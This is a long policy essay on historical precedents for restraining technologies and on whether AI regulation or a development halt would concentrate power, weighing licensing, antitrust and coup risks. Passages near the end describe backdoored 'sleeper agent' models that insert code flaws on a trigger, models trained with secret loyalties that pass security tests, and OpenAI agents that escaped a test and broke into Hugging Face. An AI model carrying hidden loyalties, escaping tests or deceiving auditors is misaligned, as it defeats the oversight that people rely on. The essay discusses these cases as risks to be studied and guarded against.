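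A large explosion in the atmosphere was impossible to hide, because it spread fallout and sent shock waves round the world. Small underground tests were easier to hide. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could detect most explosions above five kilotons, but new American data soon showed that small tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than they had thought. Talks on a permanent ban then stalled, largely over inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and America wanted about 20.

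The monitoring methods also couldn't reveal preparations. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with only a few days' warning. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, and must have been preparing them for some time. America held an underground test within about two weeks, but did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

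America lost several months of testing this way, though it still had far more warheads. A similar delay could do much more harm in a fast AI race.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal. Both superpowers moved their testing underground and kept improving their weapons. If a similar agreement on AI banned only the largest training runs, developers would presumably put more effort into whatever remained legal.

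### Genetic engineering

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. They could not enforce the request or check that others followed it, but scientists abroad did, and no serious violation came to light.

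The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and still banned the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as fears faded. An article in The Guardian gives this as an example of scientists who first banned experiments and then "successfully regulated" them.

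The seven-month delay set the field back very little, but the guidelines affected which experiments each group could do. In 1978 several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team wanted to use DNA copied from human cells, for which the NIH required the strictest containment, so it took its experiment to a British military laboratory. The young company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which wasn't subject to those requirements, and won the race. The Harvard team failed because of contamination, so the rules probably didn't decide the result. Still, an American team went abroad because of them, and a private company faced fewer restrictions than a university.

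Like many who signed the AI letter of July 2026, the biologists who called for the halt were leaders in their field. But they were giving up some experiments for a few months, at a time when hardly any companies depended on the work. They also had no influence over secret laboratories, and Soviet weapons scientists were starting to use genetic engineering at about the same time.

### Stem cells

The best figures on what a country loses by restraining a technology come from a partial halt. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, but only for work on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to derive new lines from embryos, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

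Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research fell behind. They took 16 important papers on these cells from before the policy and separately counted the American and foreign papers that later cited them. Because America's share of world science was falling anyway, they compared the results with those for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had made the breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but the government had not restricted RNA interference.

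Leaving out adjustments for the age of each paper and the year of the citation, their measure is

R = (A/F after the policy ÷ A/F before it, for stem cells) ÷ (the same for RNA interference)

where A is the number of American papers citing the earlier work and F the number of foreign ones. If the policy made no difference, R is 1.

| Period | R | American shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.49 | 51% |
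| 2002–2003 | 0.41 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 0.71 | 29% |

By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant. The August decision can't explain much of the large drop in 2001, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. According to the study, the drop came from uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put all funding proposals on hold, and that uncertainty may also explain part of the later shortfall. If so, even the threat of a halt can slow a field down.

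Output fell by about 33% on average at the top 25 American universities and about 46% elsewhere. The top universities had almost fully recovered a few years after the policy, while the others recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. But Fred Gage, of the well-known Salk Institute, said he was limiting his work in the field because it took so much time and drew resources away from other projects, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

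Furman and colleagues also found that American papers with foreign co-authors dropped only in 2001. Working with scientists in countries with looser rules seems to have been another way round the policy.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) were more optimistic in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers on these cells up to 2010 and found that Americans had contributed to 34%, the same share as in RNA interference research. They concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so the worst period for American research hardly affects the overall share.

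Even so, the work moved elsewhere. American states spent $250 million on it in 2007 alone, and publications grew in states that funded it and fell in those that didn't. California and Massachusetts together produced 42% of American papers. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity in regenerative medicine.

Countries with stricter rules lost much more than America did. Vakili and colleagues identified ten, including Germany, Japan and France, whose laws or customs held back research on embryonic stem cells. Together they published 11% of papers in that field, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells and 25% on RNA interference. Some of them may never have been very interested in the field, and Vakili and colleagues had to use their judgement in classifying countries. But a law that stopped American AI companies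 from training new models would be more like these rules than like Bush's, because companies could not use private money to get round it.

The stem cell case therefore gives some support to both objections. Research grew where the rules were looser, and inside America the richest universities coped best, because the policy restricted public money and they could raise private money. By contrast, an AI rule that applied only above a compute threshold would affect the richest developers first.

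### Edited embryos

At an international summit in December 2015, leading scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited human embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to it. The declaration was not binding. Laboratory research on embryos continued in several countries, including China, but nobody announced a pregnancy for almost three years.

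In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no criminal penalty. He needed only a small team and fairly ordinary equipment. Some foreign scientists knew about his plans, but most of the world found out after the girls were born.

In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries barely pursue genetic changes to people, though such changes could make a country more competitive and no explicit international agreement forbids them.

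This case is evidence that Beijing will punish its own scientists for breaking an international norm. But China gave up little by enforcing the norm, because any benefit from gene-edited children was decades away and the scandal embarrassed the country immediately. Chinese leaders would find it much harder to punish a company for building a model that China's factories and armed forces wanted.

### Technologies held back despite incentives

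Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, argues that economic forces are weaker than people think. She lists nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and a good deal of medicine among the technologies that caution has held back. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Sometimes a technology is delayed even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

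Her colleagues at AI Impacts have looked for "resisted technological temptations". In these cases, someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others, as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains. They have investigated three:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and might cost only a thousandth of that, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even most experiments.
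- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have banned it or regulated it heavily, at a cost of up to tens of billions of dollars a year.
- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Infecting volunteers on purpose might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. No one ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially when enforceable rules back them up. It adds that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Its biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows who could have profited from these technologies. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everybody, so no single company has much reason to fight for it, whereas an AI company can charge for its product straight away.

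Maas (2022), in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, from nuclear-powered aircraft to radiological weapons. He thinks people underestimate restraint because technologies that nobody builds leave few traces. He warns that many cases need more study. Some may not be restraint at all. For example, he suggests that electric cars declined after the 1900s partly because people considered petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries seem a simpler explanation.

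In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that lists of halted technologies prove little. They say it is easy to restrain a technology that has a good substitute, as nuclear power does, or one that pays off slowly, like human cloning. But they argue that if a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, as nuclear weapons did, someone will build it. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

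Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that Barnett and colleagues' theory is unfalsifiable, because they can dismiss any technology that people held back as not decisive enough. He is right that the theory needs an independent measure of how tempting a technology is. One possible measure is how much rivals spend on it. By that measure biological weapons were very tempting, since the Soviet Union built a huge programme in breach of a treaty, yet America gave them up. Barnett and colleagues could answer that America had nuclear weapons as a substitute. That is plausible, but it means that how tempting a technology is depends on what else a country has.

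Nuclear weapons are also a weaker precedent than advocates of a halt suggest. Only nine countries have them, because the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building any, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. But many of those governments had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. They were also deciding not to copy a weapon that others already had, whereas a halt to frontier AI would require those in the lead to stop.

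Despite what their title implies, Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a transformative technology, though not give it up for good. Most proposals for a halt ask only for a delay, so the objection is much stronger against a permanent ban on superintelligence than against a pause of a year or two.

### Which cases AI resembles

| | Military value | What outsiders could see | Cost | Who had to stop |
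|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High, but nuclear weapons were a substitute | Very little | Moderate | Two superpowers and a few other states |
| Nuclear tests | Very high | Large explosions, but not preparations | Very high | Three governments, later also France |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Unclear | Whatever scientists published | Low | A small field of specialists |
| Embryonic stem cells | None | Whatever scientists published | Fairly low | Laboratories in dozens of countries |
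| Edited embryos | None for decades | Little before a birth | Low | Any skilled team with access to embryos |
| Frontier AI | High and rising | Large data centres, but not what they compute | Very high | About a dozen companies, nearly all in two countries |

Frontier AI is most like nuclear testing in cost and number of actors. That favours a halt, because two governments could regulate nearly all the developers who matter. A rogue scientist like He Jiankui couldn't afford a frontier training run. But copying gets cheaper once somebody has built a powerful model. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop it from spreading, so a halt would be most effective before a dangerous model exists.

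AI development looks harder to monitor than nuclear testing. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a data centre training a new model may look just like one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. In this, AI is closer to biological weapons, whose makers could pass their work off as civilian research. Inspectors inside data centres would help, but the Soviet Union never accepted anything comparable during the test moratorium.

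AI also lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past. Maas mentions long projects with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. With AI, several competing companies sell every generation of their models. Public aversion to AI may be growing, but it is far weaker than the disgust at germ warfare or gene-edited babies. AI Impacts adds that two nuclear power stations are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. A norm that stopped nine out of ten developers might therefore not be enough for AI, even though it would be a great success for most technologies.

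Military value is the hardest feature to judge, because it depends on whether there is a substitute. Nixon could give up biological weapons in 1969 because he kept nuclear weapons. An American president who halted frontier training would keep today's models and far more chips than China has. If those are enough to defend the country, a halt would weaken America about as little as giving up biological weapons did. If today's models would be useless against the next generation, a halt that China didn't join would be more like giving up nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own.

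## Whether regulation or its absence would concentrate power: the two cases

Critics of AI regulation expect it to benefit today's leading companies, much as the universities with the richest donors coped best when Washington restricted money for stem cell research. Supporters of regulation argue that a few people already control AI, and that only rules can restrain them.

### The case against licensing

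In 2026, Jeremy Howard objected when Anthropic reserved its best model for its own frontier research. He had set out a fuller argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which responded to a white paper proposing safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

Howard reasons that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands such a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff keep full access, so they can study the model's weights, retrain it for any purpose and use it to build its successor.

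If AI is only moderately powerful, Howard thinks such rules would do little damage. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, he expects governments, companies and criminals to struggle for access to the full models through purchase, theft or bribery, and those who succeed to dominate everyone else. He therefore thinks licensing would do the most harm in the situation its supporters have in mind.

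In October 2023 two other researchers accused large companies of promoting such rules to protect themselves. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some of them were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned on X that if the campaign succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". Meta was giving its models away at the time, so he had a commercial interest too. Jensen Huang also has one, because his company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly every developer. At CES in January 2026, Huang said that open models were about six months behind the frontier, and that start-ups, students and almost every country wanted to take part in AI.

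Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that relying on a few suppliers makes society fragile. If thousands of applications use the same model, one flaw in it exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. And if only a handful of companies build the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to tell whether they are safe.

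### How rules could narrow the field

Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue spends 20% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.02%. The small company may give up or sell itself to the large one.

A threshold takes this burden off small firms. According to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below a set level of revenue or training spending, so they slow the leaders and leave room for smaller rivals. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would apply the rules to large developers as organisations, not to particular models or uses. That would protect start-ups, but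 a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model might escape the rules. A company that outgrew the threshold would also take on the whole cost at once, just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

A licensing requirement can stop even a company that can afford to comply with the rules. Under the system Howard criticises, a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones. The members of the licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful models, so companies and politicians would have a reason to influence them.

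Amodei's proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is closer to aircraft certification. Independent testers would check models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model's release, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei doesn't ask for licences to develop models, so newcomers could still build them. But a company whose model failed might keep using it internally. A rule that blocked only release would then widen the gap between insiders and everyone else, which is what Howard fears most.

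Regulation can also rule out open-weight models without mentioning them. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and remove its safeguards, so its developer can't guarantee that they will last. If a law required that guarantee, developers could offer only closed models, and start-ups would have to build on models rented from companies that could raise prices or launch competing products. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, calls this "digital feudalism", because users could no longer inspect or adapt the services they depend on. Exempting small developers wouldn't solve the problem, since criminals can misuse a small company's open model as easily as a large company's.

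### A state that controls the chips

A halt would need more enforcement than any of these rules. Officials would have to know who owns large numbers of chips, see what the owners are doing with them, and stop forbidden training. A government with those powers could quietly exempt its own projects or favour companies whose owners support it.

Howard thinks the surveillance would eventually reach people's homes, because volunteers could train a model together by linking their gaming computers over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A gaming card that sustained 10¹³ useful operations a second would do about 7.8 × 10¹⁹ in three months, so about 54,000 such cards could perform the required operations in that time. In practice, home connections are too slow and the cards have too little memory to train a model that size efficiently,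 and the top American models need far more computation. Inspectors could therefore start with large data centres and leave personal computers alone. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, training keeps getting cheaper, so the same capability needs fewer chips each year, and inspectors would have to watch smaller sites the longer a halt lasted.

Governments have managed to restrict nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. Compute is the nearest equivalent for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it a poor substitute, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that enforcement would keep getting more demanding, and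 that the next dangerous technology would bring calls for the same powers. They recall that American officials once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive later rolled those restrictions back, and online banking now depends on encryption. The encryption case is a good example of a harmful rule, but it also shows that governments sometimes give such powers up.

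The American government has already pressured an AI company. Earlier in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of its models, according to Platformer. If the company refused, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel production, or declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it later applied. Critics of regulation can fairly ask what Hegseth would have done if he had also controlled Anthropic's chips. But he didn't need an AI licensing law to make these threats, so leaving AI unregulated doesn't protect companies from political pressure. A law that limited what officials may demand might protect them better.

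### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The quarrel seems to have started with SB 53, the California transparency law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.

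Anthropic's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motives, because a company might support the rule either for safety or to hurt its rivals. It is more useful to ask whom the rule burdens. If small firms are exempt, the rule can't do much to keep them out. It could still favour Anthropic over OpenAI or SpaceXAI if it requires practices that Anthropic has already adopted and they haven't. So the charge that Anthropic wants to hurt its rivals is more convincing when those rivals are other giants than when they are start-ups, at least while the thresholds are high enough to exempt small firms.

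By August 2026 Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive with very few companies. Aviation, which Amodei takes as his model, has only two big makers of large airliners, although the enormous cost of designing one probably explains this more than certification does.

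### When the leaders slow down together

If competing AI companies agree to slow down, American law may treat them as a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, so it doesn't apply to a company that slows down by itself. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause has the same form, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

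Even under the rule of reason, a safety motive might not protect companies. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it contradicted the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't their customers. The companies would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

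The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Development resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but Felstead doubts that a company pausing alone would achieve much. A formal agreement would work better but carry the greatest risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would decide when they had to pause. Notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

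A lawsuit followed within a week of the laboratory heads' appeal in September 2026. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The theory is that a slowdown could harm people who pay for subscriptions, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The plaintiffs have no leaked emails. They rely on what executives said in public:

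- Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.
- Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.
- The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. If a court treated the slowdown as a limit on output, the companies' sincerity would be no defence. But the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and companies can work together on safety, or call for a slower industry in the same week as each other, without agreeing on a pace. Anthropic's delay in November looks more like its own decision, since the other companies made no matching delays.

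The companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, a request the Trump administration calls "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sacks told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He advised them to simply agree not to build superintelligence. But that is roughly the kind of agreement that Felstead says may be illegal, so companies that followed his advice could end up in court.

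The accusations of forming a cartel and digging a moat don't fit together very well. A cartel makes money by restricting supply, but it loses customers if outsiders can keep supplying them. If the leading AI companies only agreed among themselves to slow down, Meta, Chinese developers and start-ups would catch up. The leaders would have a moat only if the government also held back everyone behind them, for example with an approval process that newcomers found hard to pass. An exemption combined with such a process therefore deserves more suspicion than either alone.

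Some critics of the exemption still support cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but suggest ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. ProMarket, writing about an earlier alliance against AI-enabled hacking, recommends that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a planned collaboration in advance. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption. He would prefer Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Companies would also no longer decide when to stop.

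### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to who would be in charge of slowing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

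Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government requires supervision and can fine the banks. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them as much as Anthropic pays its staff, they will depend on the people they are supposed to check. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside, they will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

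In November Amodei answered part of this by including embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation. If Congress required them, Anthropic could no longer dismiss them at will. The problem of pay would remain unless the law also funded evaluators independently, for example through a levy on all large developers, and barred them from joining the companies for some years afterwards.

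Sacks and Karpf both suspect the companies of writing their own rules, but Sacks wants fewer rules and would let product liability and the market discipline the companies. Karpf wants the government to write the rules and enforce them, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation, but not on terms that Anthropic and OpenAI set. Evidence of regulatory capture can't settle this disagreement, because it may be a reason for better regulators as much as for less regulation.

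### How AI concentrates without rules

Howard thinks licensing would make the concentration of AI worse, but by his own account there would be plenty of it even if governments did nothing. Companies with full access to the best models can build new ones faster, so the leaders pull further ahead. Google also has more data than anyone else, makes its own AI chips and runs its own data centres.

Other parts of the industry are concentrated too. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market and are expanding into the businesses above and below it in the supply chain. Large AI companies also own stakes in one another, and *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) says this distorts competition. Open-weight models only partly solve the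 problem. A start-up can download one for free, but if the model is too big for its own computers, it will probably have to rent chips from one of the same three companies.

A race between countries could concentrate AI further. Developers who fear that China will copy their work have a reason to publish less, and governments that consider AI decisive in war have a reason to take control of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to race, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Such a project might be well guarded against spies, but it would put the most capable AI in the hands of a few officials and contractors, out of sight of customers, rivals and most of Congress. So people who oppose regulation because it centralises power have good reason to worry about a race too.

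Competition between companies offers some protection, because the American leaders are so evenly matched that none can yet dictate terms to the others. But if AI research accelerated sharply, one company could pull far ahead before the others could catch up.

### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine the most extreme outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three ways in which AI makes this easier:

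- **Loyal AI workers.** A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalties.** People inside an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly. It might pass every security test and act only after the army had installed it in its robots.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until nobody could resist them.

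The first of these removes an old protection against coups, which is that plotters today need help from many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. A plot that needs 500 people then has a 0.7% chance that nobody refuses or talks, while a plot that needs five has a 95% chance. These numbers are only an illustration, because real conspirators influence one another.

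Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalties would be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, even though the researchers had planted it and knew what to look for, which an outside auditor wouldn't. But inserting a flaw in computer code is much simpler than overthrowing a government, and nobody has shown that a model could carry out a plan to do that.

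The paper recommends that AI companies set rules against using their models for coups, enforce those rules against their own executives, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. It recommends that governments oversee frontier developers more closely, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Some of these measures would have to be regulation, since a company's head could cancel a voluntary audit. But sharing models and using several suppliers would spread power, as opponents of licensing want.

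Amodei similarly warns that fast progress could allow "a surprise seizure of power", perhaps by a government whose automated drones obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would have refused. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee fully autonomous weapons. The understanding between Trump and Xi that people should stay involved in military decisions would also help if both keep it, because those people could refuse unlawful orders.

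More oversight could backfire if the people plotting a coup were in the government. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would benefit from having inspectors in every laboratory and the power to decide which models the public may use. Rules against coups therefore need to bind officials as well as companies, and people outside the executive must be able to enforce them.

### Where the two cases meet

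Both groups fear that somebody will control AI without answering to anyone, and they agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Howard supports rules on high-risk uses and would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Davidson and his co-authors could accept all of that. The serious disagreements are over licences, limits on open-weight models and a halt.

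Whether someone supports those measures depends partly on whom they trust least. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) mentions three candidates that people propose for keeping AI safe: the government, a "safety conscious" laboratory, and an AI that is itself aligned. Each arrangement, including wide access, has its own way of going wrong:

| Who has the most capable AI | What could go wrong | What might prevent it |
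|---|---|---|
| A few lightly regulated companies | Insiders build in secret loyalties or keep the best models for themselves | Compulsory audits, competition |
| A few licensed companies | They influence the regulator and keep rivals out | Thresholds, courts, public decisions |
| One government project | Leaders use loyal AI to stay in power | Legislators with full access, several suppliers |
| Anyone who downloads it | Criminals misuse it and nobody can recall it | Better defences throughout society |

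Companies have more technical knowledge than governments, but governments have armies, police and the power to make laws. Independent courts and fair elections are a reason to trust the state more than companies, since voters can replace its leaders but not Anthropic's. Where those checks are weak, giving the state control of compute is much riskier. So two people who agree about AI may still disagree about a licensing board if one of them expects the present government to choose its members.

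The other disagreement is whether it is safe to give everyone access. Howard points out that most people aren't criminals and would use powerful AI to protect themselves and others. But the damage one person can do matters as much as the proportion of good people. If one person in ten million wanted to release a deadly virus, a billion users would include a hundred of them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a terrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments should screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also note that tools for automatically finding computer security flaws have been freely available for years and have become an important defence. These are good reasons to strengthen defences whatever happens to AI, but they are less reassuring if open models improve faster than hospitals and power companies can repair their systems.

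Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. A law that covered only products on the market would have missed the break-in, even if testing counts as a kind of use. Howard's claim that "we have time" also looks less plausible now. He cited an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043, but three years later AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. His warning about concentrated power doesn't depend on that estimate, and is more urgent if the estimate was wrong.

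Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a dilemma. Limiting access might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market. Spreading open models would help against ordinary abuses of power but might release a superintelligence that nobody can control. They think such a release is unlikely enough to favour openness for now, but they want governments to be ready to change course. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will probably want the limits already in place.

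There are options in between. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but doesn't want a handful of companies to decide who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. If the commons gave outside scientists full access to powerful models without publishing the weights, it would reduce the companies' advantage without making the models available to any criminal who wanted them. However, somebody would still have to choose the scientists, and spies could steal the weights from each additional laboratory that held them.

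A halt would affect concentration differently from a licence. If it applied only above a compute threshold, the field might become more equal, because the leaders would have to stop while smaller companies continued until they reached the same limit. The leaders could no longer use their best models to build better ones, which is how Howard expects them to pull away. This would work only if the government did not exempt its own projects and the companies did not carry on in secret. Whoever decided when the halt ended and who could restart first would also have great power over the industry, so the law imposing it would have to settle both questions in advance.

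## What rules have done to competition, and what AI rules do now

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its benefit. Each firm stands to gain a lot from a rule that keeps newcomers out, while each customer loses only a little, so the firms lobby harder.

If Stigler was right, today's AI leaders should want regulation and profit from it. Economists have measured who gains and loses from rules in other industries, and the results depend a lot on which firms have to comply.

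### Privacy law and small suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, covers nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whatever its size. It is therefore a good test of how a rule without a size threshold affects small firms.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, began, sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. Concentration is usually measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, so ten equal firms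 score 1,000 and two score 5,000.

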